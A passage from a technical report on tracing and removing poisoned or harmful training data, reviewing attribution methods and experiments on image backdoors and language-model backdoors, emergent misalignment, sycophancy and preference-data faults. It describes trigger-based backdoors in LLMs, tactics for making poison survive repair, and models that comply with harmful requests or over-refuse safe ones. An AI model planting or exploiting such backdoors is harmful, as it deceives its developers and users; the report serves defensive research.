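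The process ends when it can't discard any more examples, and those that remain are the suspects. It works because innocent data don't support the wrong answer, so forgetting them should leave that answer as strong as before or make it stronger. In one CIFAR-10 test, the loss on the wrong answer was 0.09 in the original model, 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent cluster, and 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one. That gap is wide enough for even a crude form of forgetting to tell the clusters apart.

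In nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Five of the nine used clean-label attacks, in which the poisons have correct labels and only their inputs are altered. A search took about 11 minutes for the simplest attack on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 3.5 hours on ImageNet.

These results are excellent, but in the four tests with wrong labels, poison made up 10% of the training data. In the running example, the 300 corrupt examples are only 0.16% of the 190,000 since day 11. Precision depends heavily on this share. In the simplest CIFAR-10 test, the method wrongly flagged about 25 of 45,000 clean images. The same error rate would wrongly flag about 105 of the company's harmless examples, and precision would fall from 99.5% to about 74%, which would still be a very good result for the company. But this calculation assumes that the clustering step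 could still isolate a group about sixty times rarer, which is far from certain. The clean-label attacks used fewer poisons, so they offer some reassurance.

### Changing the query to expose the poisons

Δ-Influence, which Li and colleagues built on EK-FAC, returns to scoring individual examples and needs only one bad output. The examples with the most influence on that output include many clean ones, so the method changes the query and looks for examples whose scores drop sharply.

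Suppose an attacker adds a small patch to some training photographs and labels them all "truck". The trained model then labels any picture with the patch "truck". The company notices when the model mislabels a picture of a dog, and it uses that picture, with the label "truck", as the query. Δ-Influence makes several altered queries by blurring, rotating or recolouring the picture and giving it a random label, such as "frog". The poisoned photographs' scores fall sharply, because training on them pushed the model towards "truck" and away from "frog". A clean photograph may also have had a high score because of an incidental similarity, such as the background, but its score changes with no consistent pattern.

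For a training example z, a query q and an alteration g_j, the change is:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z, g_j) = \mathcal{I}(z, g_j(q)) - \mathcal{I}(z, q)$$

A high score means that z makes the query's label more likely. (The paper prints the influence function with the opposite sign, but its decision rule only makes sense with the sign used here.) A single alteration gives a weak signal, because some clean examples also lose a lot of influence by chance. The method therefore uses several alterations and flags z if the score falls by more than a set threshold for nearly all of them. The developer chooses how many exceptions to allow, normally between zero and three.

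In the CIFAR-10 test with the frequency trigger (an attack described below), the method found all 500 poisons when only the label was changed, but its precision was 6.3%. Changing only the picture raised precision to 28.9% but missed almost three-quarters of the poisons. With both changes, the method found all 500 at a precision of 13.3%. A chatbot's answer has no class label to swap. The nearest equivalent might be to reword the prompt and pair it with a different answer, but Li and colleagues tested only images.

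They trained ResNet-18, a standard small image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in 100 classes. They used three attacks:

- BadNet adds a small patch to the corner of an image and changes its label. The model then gives the attacker's label to other images with the patch.
- The frequency trigger does the same with a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which is hard for people or software to notice.
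- Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack. It makes faint changes to correctly labelled images so that training on them causes the model to misclassify one particular image, which the attacker never alters.

The team retrained the model without the flagged examples and counted the repair as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six combinations of attack and dataset. Plain EK-FAC succeeded in three, as did an older method that clusters activations. The table gives precision and recall for Δ-Influence and EK-FAC. The last column gives the approximate number of examples Δ-Influence flagged, calculated from the other figures.

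| Dataset and attack | Poisons | EK-FAC precision / recall | Δ-Influence precision / recall | Flagged by Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 500 | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% | 3,760 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 0.8% / 17.4% | 3.3% / 19.4% | 2,940 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 500 | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% | 2,820 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 125 | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% | 4,310 |
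| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 0.4% / 47.2% | 2.1% / 62.4% | 3,710 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 350 | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% | 910 |

The team tuned the thresholds on a small validation set to balance detection against false alarms. A company facing an unfamiliar attack would find this tuning harder because it would not yet know which examples were bad.

### The harmless examples on the list

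Δ-Influence flagged about 3,760 images, or 7.5% of the training set, to catch the 500 frequency-trigger poisons in CIFAR-10, and about 3,260 of those images were clean. EK-FAC's precision was only 2.9%, so catching the same 500 meant flagging more than 17,000 images, about a third of the dataset.

Losing a few thousand clean images reduced accuracy only modestly. In the CIFAR-10 test with Witches' Brew, the model was 91.0% accurate on ordinary pictures after retraining without the flagged images, compared with 92.2% when the team removed only poisons.

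If the company found all 300 corrupt examples at a precision of 13.3%, it would flag about 2,260 examples, including about 1,960 harmless ones, and keep nearly 99% of the data that a full revert would discard. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because poison made up 1% of the data in the CIFAR-10 test and is rarer in the company's data. Δ-Influence wrongly flagged 6.6% of the clean images in that test. The same rate among the company's 189,700 harmless examples would produce about 12,500 false alarms and reduce precision to 2.3%. Precision also fell on CIFAR-100 when poison was rarer. It was 2.9% with 125 frequency-trigger poisons instead of 500, although the method again found them all.

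Even at the pessimistic figure, the company would discard about 12,800 examples and keep 177,000, which is much better than the full revert. But if the corrupt examples all concern one subject, many of the false alarms may concern it too, and the repaired chatbot could lose most of what it had learned about that subject.

The company can also use more than one harmful answer. On Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, Li and colleagues ran the method on five affected images and looked for training examples that it flagged repeatedly. For BadNet, precision rose from 49.0% to 66.7%, and ten images barely improved on that. For the frequency trigger, precision rose only from 25.8% to 27.5%. Recall stayed above 99% in both cases.

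The harmful output is a more reliable query than a corrupt example the company has already found. Querying with a known corrupt example can fail badly. When Li and colleagues did this for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found only 8.4% of the poisons, and the attack still worked every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100, the same approach found 84% and ended the attack. They suggest that one poison affects another more weakly and less clearly than all the poisons together affect the misclassified image.

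### How many poisons can a repair miss?

On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 Witches' Brew poisons, but retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When Li and colleagues instead kept those 97 and removed the other 403, the attack still worked every time. The results on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern.

The 403 poisons were clearly not necessary for the attack. The evidence that the 97 were responsible is slightly weaker, because the successful repair also removed about 2,840 clean images, while the comparison removed only poisons. Some of those clean images may have contributed to the misclassification. A fairer comparison would have removed a similar number of clean images along with the 403 poisons.

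Shan and colleagues found a similar pattern in an attack on face recognition, where the trigger was a pair of glasses and their method missed 2.9% of the poisons. When they reran the attack without the missed poisons, its success rate fell by only 0.08%. Removing the same number at random lowered it by 1.02%, so the missed poisons had contributed very little. For clean-label attacks, they suggest that some of the subtle changes do not work, and that these failed poisons are the ones their method misses. When they allowed the attacker to make larger changes, the attack succeeded more often and recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4%.

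Li and colleagues report that with the frequency trigger, by contrast, the model recovered only after they had removed nearly all of the poisoned examples.

Goel and colleagues had already found something similar for BadNet, in the paper that introduced corrective unlearning. Their definition makes it possible to measure how much a repair depends on recall. Let S_m be the set of manipulated training examples and S_f the part of it that the developer has identified. The share identified is:

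$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

A corrective method receives the trained model, the training data and S_f, but no information about the rest of S_m. Goel and colleagues measure the corrected model's accuracy separately on the inputs that the manipulation affects, such as every image with the trigger, and on all other inputs. A good method restores accuracy on the affected inputs even when α is small. A researcher can compare methods by the smallest α at which each reaches, say, 90% of the accuracy of a model retrained without any of the manipulated data.

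They applied this test to retraining from scratch without S_f. They put a BadNet trigger on 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and found that retraining brought no improvement when the developer had identified less than 80% of the poisoned images. Even at 80%, the 100 remaining poisoned images, only 0.2% of the training set, kept the backdoor working. Retraining also did poorly on a set of medical scans until the developer had found most of the poisons. One unlearning method, which weakens selected weights, removed the BadNet backdoor with only 10% of the poisons known, but it damaged the model's general accuracy.

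In another experiment, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. This time, retraining helped steadily more as they identified more of the bad labels, with no threshold.

The clean data probably explain the contrast. After the swap, the training set still contains 5,000 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs, which counteract the wrong labels, so each wrong label the developer removes reduces their effect a little. But no clean image contains the BadNet patch, so nothing in the data counteracts the association between the patch and a certain class. A hundred examples can teach the model that association about as well as five hundred, so removing four hundred changes almost nothing.

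How the developer chooses what to remove also matters. Goel and colleagues assume that S_f is a random sample of the poisons, as it would be if staff carefully checked a random part of the data. Attribution instead tends to find the most influential poisons first. This helps greatly against Witches' Brew, where a few poisons cause nearly all of the effect, but it helps little against a patch, because the poisons are nearly interchangeable and the result depends on how many are left.

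For attacks with interchangeable poisons, a simple rule follows. If the attacker planted N poisons and the attack needs about k of them, the repair works only if fewer than k remain, which means:

$$\text{recall} > 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

If the attack needs 100 examples to work, the company could stop it by finding just over two-thirds of the 300 planted. If it needs only 20, the company would have to find more than 93%. An attacker can increase the share the company must find by planting more examples than the attack needs. If the attacker planted 3,000 when 100 would be enough, the company would have to find almost 97%.

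This rule also helps reconcile two statements about BadNet that seem to conflict. Li and colleagues call it relatively easy to remove and say that a repair doesn't have to find every poison, while Goel and colleagues found that it survived with 80% removed. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues needed 350 poisons for BadNet to work, compared with 125 for the frequency trigger, so their BadNet attack could fail with many poisons still in place. Goel and colleagues used a different patch and different networks, and 100 poisons were plenty for their version to work.

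### The count matters more than the percentage

In tests on language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a large amount of clean data mostly does not cancel the effect of whatever poisons the repair missed (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce nonsense. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training data.

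Fine-tuning, which is closer to the company's situation, gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service showed the same pattern. The result also fits the simulated rating attacks of Hillel and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones were effective.

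The company should therefore ask how many corrupt examples remain in its data, whatever percentage it has found. If it finds 80% of the 300, 60 remain. They would be only 0.03% of the 190,000 examples, but that doesn't show that they are harmless. Whether 60 are enough to cause the harmful behaviour depends on the attack, and the threshold between 100 and 250 that Souly and colleagues found applies to one simple behaviour in models trained from scratch. The company could estimate its own threshold by training from the day-11 checkpoint with, for example, 20, 60 and 100 of the examples it is sure are corrupt, and checking how many it takes for the harmful behaviour to appear.

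Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were packed into each batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of update steps on poisoned data, so putting several poisoned examples in the same step partly wastes them. In the company's case, 300 examples spread over three days would mostly fall in separate batches, which is more efficient for the attacker.

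Later clean training helps somewhat. Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, and then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, but at different rates depending on how they had mixed in the poison, and they drew no general rule from their few cases. The effect of the attack on the company's model has already persisted through 16 days of later training. A replay with only a few of the corrupt examples left might produce a weaker behaviour that does fade, but the company shouldn't rely on that.

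These experiments all involve backdoors, which depend on triggers that are almost absent from clean data. Data that corrupts a model by accident may be more like the swapped labels, since other users will often supply examples that contradict it. If so, a repair with moderate recall should still improve the model moderately.

### Removing accounts instead of examples

When the company is unsure about individual examples, it may still be able to identify who supplied them. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together without revealing their data to one another. The method starts from one misclassified input and ranks the contributors by their responsibility for it.

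UTrace compares each training example's gradient with the query's at several checkpoints, much as TracIn does. It uses only the angle between the two gradients, so an example doesn't get a high score just because its gradient is large. It then averages the highest scores in each contributor's data, typically the top 32, because averaging all the scores would hide an attacker whose examples are 99.9% ordinary.

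The team divided CIFAR-10 among ten contributors and made between one and four of them malicious. They used mistakes by unpoisoned models to set a cut-off score that would flag innocent contributors only 0.1% of the time. For BadNet, UTrace identified at least 95% of the malicious contributors. For Witches' Brew, it identified the malicious contributor in half of the tests when there was only one, and identified none when there were four. However, the top-ranked contributor in the Witches' Brew tests was always malicious, so a company that investigates from the top down could use the ranking even when no score passes the cut-off.

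Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with an approach that unlearns each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the mistake disappears. This approach works well against a lone attacker. But if two contributors hold the same poisoned examples, the mistake remains when either one's data is unlearned, so neither is identified. In a test with mislabelled examples from one part of the data, the approach identified 92% of malicious contributors when there was one and less than 2% when there were four. UTrace's rate fell from 72% to 24%.

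Leave-one-out scores for single examples have the same difficulty. If the company's attack needs 100 examples and 300 are present, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so even an exact leave-one-out score would be close to zero. At a given checkpoint, gradient similarity does not depend on how many copies of an example there are, so it can still identify the poisoned examples. Gradient similarity may therefore detect redundant poison better than leave-one-out scores, even though it is a weaker measure of cause and effect.

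UTrace ranked contributors less accurately than the unlearning approach against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, and both methods identified few of them at the strict cut-off when there were four to find. Rose and colleagues tested only 10 or 20 contributors, each with thousands of examples, whereas a chatbot company may have a great many accounts with a few examples each.

Removing whole accounts can still make up for poor recall. Suppose five accounts each submitted 60 of the company's 300 corrupt examples, and attribution finds only 20% of them, or about 12 per account. At the 6.6% false-alarm rate from the CIFAR-10 test, a harmless account with 60 examples would have about four flagged by chance. The five accounts would stand out, and the company would remove all 300 corrupt examples by dropping everything those accounts submitted. A few innocent accounts would probably look just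 as suspicious, particularly if their users had asked about the same subject, but dropping them too would lose only a few hundred examples. Shan and colleagues and Rose and colleagues both want very high precision because they expect their methods to support accusations. A company that only leaves an account's data out of the next training run can tolerate more mistakes.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, apply the same idea to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. They found that defences meant to keep poison out during training often have limited effect when many participants are malicious or their data differ greatly, which makes it more important to trace the source afterwards.

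An attacker who opens 300 accounts and submits one corrupt example from each would defeat removal by account. The company would then have to group the examples by something else the accounts share, such as registration time or network.

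## Does removing the top-ranked examples remove harmful behaviour from a language model?

A language model's bad behaviour is harder to trace than a wrong label on a photograph because it can take many forms, appear in only some answers and draw on thousands of examples that each encourage it slightly. Several teams have tried counterfactual retraining on open language models. The behaviour disappeared in some experiments, but in others removing the top-ranked quarter of the data reduced it little more than removing a random quarter.

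### A fault that nobody planted

The research institute AllenAI publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo 2 language models, so outsiders can repeat the training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a fault in the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused harmful requests. After preference training with DPO, it still refused most of them, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The web version of the paper, published by Aranguri's employer, Goodfire, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The model never complied with the request alone, but complied 95% of the time when the word limit followed it.

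The fault came from the way AllenAI built its 378,341 preference pairs. For each prompt, it collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. It used the highest-graded answer as the preferred response and picked one of the others at random as the rejected response. On some harmful prompts, GPT-4o graded an answer that complied above a refusal, so the pair taught the model to comply, while other pairs taught it to refuse.

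Xiao and Aranguri measured the fault by sampling 100 answers to each of 120 real user requests that combined something harmful with a formatting instruction. Another language model classified 7.63% of the answers as harmful, and its labels matched a human's on 90.6% of a sample of 500. The checkpoint from before preference training scored close to zero on the same requests.

They then ranked the pairs with a probing vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents the change from refusing to complying. They first found 150 prompts on which only the preference-trained model complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present. For each prompt pᵢ, they took a harmful answer hᵢ from that model and a harmless answer sᵢ from the earlier checkpoint. Let ā(p, r) be the activations at layer 20 of the earlier checkpoint, averaged over the tokens of response r to prompt p. The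 probing vector is:

$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left[\bar a(p_i, h_i) - \bar a(p_i, s_i)\right]$$

Each preference pair also has a direction, from its rejected response y_l to its preferred response y_w:

$$d = \bar a(x, y_w) - \bar a(x, y_l)$$

The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{v \cdot d}{\|v\|\,\|d\|}$$

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model towards the kind of answer it gave when it misbehaved, and a score near −1 means it pushes the other way. In a check of the probing vector, adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations while the model answered raised the harmful response rate from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, but barely changed it on those without. In the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful or crude, the preferred response complied, and the rejected one refused. One request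 was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response was the refusal.

### Filtering, swapping labels and dropping sources

Xiao and Aranguri removed the 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 top-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint, which this report calls a replay. In a second set of runs, they kept those pairs but swapped the labels, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They compared the probing vector with LESS, random choice and an LLM judge, a language model that rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair. The table gives the harmful response rate after retraining. With no intervention, the rate was 7.63%.

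| Ranking | Filter 3,000 | Filter 12,000 | Filter 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Probing vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| LLM judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

Filtering 30,000 pairs with the probing vector removed almost two-thirds of the behaviour, while removing pairs at random changed little. This is the best evidence so far that attribution can trace a naturally occurring fault in a language model to its training data.

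It is less clear which method is best. With only 3,000 pairs removed, less than 1% of the data, the LLM judge and LESS did better than the probing vector. A company that wants to keep its data might prefer to remove only 3,000, since removing ten times as many lowered the best rate only from 3.48% to 2.86%. LESS did worse with 30,000 pairs removed than with 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest this is because gradients measure a local sensitivity that becomes noisy further down the ranking. Variation between training runs may also play a part. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for this variation, and the three random removals differed by 1.5 percentage points, so the gap between 2.86% and 3.61% could be due to chance.

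Swapping 30,000 labels brought the rate down to 1.66%, but swapping 30,000 random labels also lowered it, to 4.96%. Wrong labels probably weaken the preference training as a whole, including the part that caused the fault. The side effects fit this explanation. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.5% to 68–70% with every ranking. With the probing vector, the share of safe requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 6.8% to 11.2%.

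Filtering had much smaller side effects. With 30,000 pairs removed using the probing vector, the model scored 72.9% on GSM8K and wrongly refused 9.2% of safe requests. Reverting fully to the checkpoint from before preference training would have almost eliminated the harmful behaviour, but that checkpoint scored only 53.8% on GSM8K and wrongly refused 14.4% of safe requests. Filtering therefore kept nearly all of preference training's gains on these tests but left more than a third of the harmful behaviour.

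Removing every pair that involved certain source models gave the lowest harmful response rate. Xiao and Aranguri counted how many of each source model's preferred responses were among the top 3,000 pairs, then dropped every pair that included a response from any of the four most over-represented models. With the ordinary probing vector, this lowered the rate to 2.33%. A variant compares each pair with the 150 individual differences and keeps the highest similarity. With this variant, the four most over-represented models were the same except that GPT-4o replaced Gemma-2-9B, and dropping them lowered the rate to 1.17%, with no loss on GSM8K.

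These four models had written 92,622 of the preferred responses, so dropping them removed at least 24% of the data, although fewer than 1.5% of each model's preferred responses were in the top 3,000. The four models chosen from the LLM judge's ranking had written only about 32,000 preferred responses, and dropping those gave a rate of 3.03%. Part of the variant's advantage over the LLM judge may therefore come from removing more data. A control that dropped four randomly chosen models would have helped to settle this. Even so, the result supports removing suspicious accounts instead of single examples, as long as the company can do without the rest of the data from those accounts.

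Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing with the probing vector, $320 with LESS and $500 with the LLM judge. The $30 does not include finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction, from both checkpoints. This gave a language model 3.2 million answers to score, more than four times as many as the LLM judge read to rank the data. A company that already has a log of harmful answers could skip most of this work.

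The paper also proposes finding unknown faults by clustering test prompts with the training pairs that push in the same direction. One cluster contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. But Goodfire says the team first noticed this fault while reading chat logs, and does not claim that clustering alone would have found it.

### Mixtures with a known bad half

Recall and precision could not be calculated in the OLMo 2 study because nobody knew exactly which pairs were bad. Rosser and Lee built a mixture with known bad examples as a preliminary check for a study they published in July 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They combined 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad content also behaves badly on unrelated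 subjects. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Ranking | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation direction | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

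Rosser and Lee's probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from made-up good and bad answers. Filtering with the probe removed most of the behaviour, and filtering with the LLM judge removed all of it. EK-FAC, the method most closely based on the influence function, did only slightly better than chance. EK-FAC left fewer bad examples in the data than the activation direction did, but the model retrained on its filtered data gave twice as many misaligned answers. Perhaps the bad examples that EK-FAC missed were more damaging, though one retraining per method isn't enough to establish that.

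The LLM judge reads each example and decides whether it looks like it would encourage the behaviour, without using the trained model. This works well for reckless financial advice, which is recognisable from the text. It would work less well for the planted claim that a "wag" is an African animal unless someone told the judge what to look for, and it might miss examples whose harm is not visible in the text.

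Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this second situation. They fine-tuned two open models on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. They measured how "evil" or sycophantic each model's answers had become on other subjects. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait for all four datasets. Training one of the models on only the most influential 10 to 20% of examples often made its answers more "evil" than training it on the whole mixture.

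Their method changes the query. An ordinary influence function asks which examples made a particular harmful answer more likely, and that answer contains many words unrelated to the harm. One of their models, for example, answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and speech laws along the way. The training examples that the ordinary influence function ranked highest were largely about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence uses a direction v that represents the trait, found from the model's activations. If a(q, θ) is the activation produced by the harmful answer q at a chosen layer, the influence of training example z on the trait is:

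$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\left[v \cdot a(q, \hat\theta)\right]^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that giving z more weight would strengthen the trait. (The paper's version leaves out the minus sign.) With this change, the top examples were about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues also derive faster methods from the formula. Replacing the Hessian with the identity and ignoring how the weights affect the activations gives projection difference, which measures how much further along v the training answer lies than the answer the model would have written itself. Vector filter uses only the training answer's position along v. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, projection difference 142 and vector filter 57. At those speeds, the company in the running example could score its 190,000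 examples in about 3 hours with vector filter, or in about 62 hours with Concept Influence plus the time needed to prepare the Hessian.

The methods that need less compute worked well when the bad data resembled the bad behaviour, as with extreme opinions. They were much less reliable for the wrong mathematics, where vector filter sometimes failed entirely. A wrong sum does not resemble evil behaviour, so the activations it produces are a poor guide to whether training on it will make the model evil. Concept Influence still worked there because it accounts for the example's effect on the weights.

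### When the bad examples are rare

Half of the data is a far larger share than most companies would face. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a mixture much closer to the running example, with 97 harmful conversations hidden among about 41,700 others. That is a share of 0.23%, compared with the company's 0.16%. To make the task harder, 127 of the others were conversations in which the user asked for something harmful and the model answered safely. A second version used 65 harmful conversations.

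DABUF ranks training examples by gradient similarity, much like LESS. Using a whole harmful answer as the query worked poorly, because most of the words in a long answer are harmless and their gradients outweighed the rest. Instead, a classifier picks out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, researchers check these by hand, and the confirmed ones serve as the query. DABUF beat commercial and open moderation classifiers by up to 7.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall, and retraining without the flagged examples made the models safer. For gender bias, where the outputs were short, DABUF used the outputs directly, and its advantage was as large as 44.1%.

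Querying with known bad examples worked here, but Li and colleagues found that querying with a known poison could fail badly on images. This may be because harmful conversations share words and subjects, whereas in the image attack that gave the worst result, each poison contained a different faint pattern, so one poison was little help in finding the others.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026 version) reduces the harmless words' contribution to the activations or gradients of both the query and the training examples before comparing them. According to the paper, this significantly improves attribution and outperforms moderation classifiers in filtering out jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and in detecting gender bias. The company's day-30 query will probably consist of long chatbot answers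 with one bad claim in each, so it seems worth first trying a method like this, or simply cutting the query down to the bad claims.

### Bad ratings in a reward model

Where a developer trains a separate reward model on preference pairs, the bad ratings affect the chatbot only through that model's scores. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied attribution to the reward model itself. If r(x, y) is the score that it gives to response y, its loss on a pair is:

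$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

The query is the reward model's total loss on a small set of trusted pairs. A training pair is suspect if giving it more weight would increase that loss, because the model's scores would then match the trusted judgements less well.

Min and colleagues trained reward models on 15,000 pairs from a public dataset of human ratings, after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. Their influence scores detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several methods for finding outliers. They compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so after one pass through the data they could score it against a new query within seconds. When they applied the method to the original dataset, human reviewers judged that 47 of 100 flagged pairs were mislabelled.

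The choice of trusted pairs largely determines what the method can find. For the sycophancy experiment, Min and colleagues used 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. A company would need to suspect sycophancy before it could build such a set. But it would not need harmful outputs from the chatbot, so it could check each day's ratings before training on them.

For OpenAI's GPT-4o update, this method would have helped only if a small minority of raters had been responsible for rewarding flattery. After cleaning the reward model, the developer also has to repeat the reinforcement learning that used its scores.

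### Habits that survived filtering

After the check on financial advice, Rosser and Lee applied the same methods to habits that a model had picked up from ordinary fine-tuning data. They began with a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 checkpoint taken after mid-training, a stage of 100 billion tokens that concentrates on mathematics, code, following instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples of AllenAI's data and chose seven behaviours that had become more common:

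- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical theories
- leaning towards liberal political answers
- leaning towards the views of the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

The test for each behaviour was to remove the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number at random. Refusal fell clearly. The other six behaviours generally fell no more than with random removal, whichever method had ranked the data. Removing the examples ranked highest by the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that retraining had gone badly, and the model behaved like the unimproved checkpoint on everything else.

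Removing 10% of the data, chosen for its influence on the phrase "your feelings are valid", did not make the model use the phrase less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". When Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, the share of the model's answers that contained bold text also did not fall.

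Their explanation is that fine-tuning elicited most of these habits rather than taught them. Mid-training had already exposed the model to a lot of chatbot-style text, including data that overlaps with the fine-tuning set. On this view, the checkpoint already contained something like an assistant character that combined formatting, balance and sympathy. Almost any examples of helpful answers could make the model adopt that character consistently, with all of its traits.

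To test this, they fine-tuned the same checkpoint on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Neither set has much to do with politics or feelings, but the broad habits still appeared. Formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after the full fine-tuning, and refusal did not increase. If coding problems are enough to bring out a political leaning, no short list of political examples is responsible for it, and an attribution method can't succeed by finding a better list.

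Kowal and colleagues found a similar result with real conversations. They ranked the English part of OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, by its effect on the evil trait, and fine-tuned a model on only the safest 5%. The model followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, scoring 67 on a standard test, up from 38 before fine-tuning. Its score for evil was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on all the data and about 0.5 before fine-tuning. The ability to act as an assistant evidently depended on very little of the data, while the harmful tendency was more sensitive to the choice of conversations, though it was slight even in the model trained on all the data.

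Rosser and Lee's results come from a small, quick fine-tuning run. They trained a LoRA adapter, rather than all the weights, on a 1% sample of the dataset. The resulting model gave usable answers as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for AllenAI's finished model. Longer training on more data might teach habits that this short run only elicited. The published account also covers only one model family, so the finding needs repeating on others. But the same methods had worked on the financial mixture, so a simple error in the rankings is unlikely to explain the failure.

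### Rewriting the answers instead of deleting them

Influential examples can also be rewritten instead of deleted. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts of such examples and replaced the answers. Their main target was abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then retrained each model with the selected examples deleted, given double weight or given new answers, keeping the data in the same order each time.

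Deleting the top-ranked examples or giving them extra weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the influence scores predicted. Rewriting their answers as abstentions consistently made the model abstain more often, and rewriting them so that it always answered made it abstain less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. The scores had therefore identified prompts where a new answer would change the model's behaviour, even though the original answers had little effect.

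A further test on refusals applied the method to the version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. The model's initial safety score on one benchmark of harmful requests was 0.792. Deleting the examples that supposedly weakened refusal left the score at 0.784. Replacing the answers in the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal with new refusals raised it to 0.880, compared with 0.795 when random examples were used instead. However, replacing the answers in the selected examples also made the model much too cautious, and its score on harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

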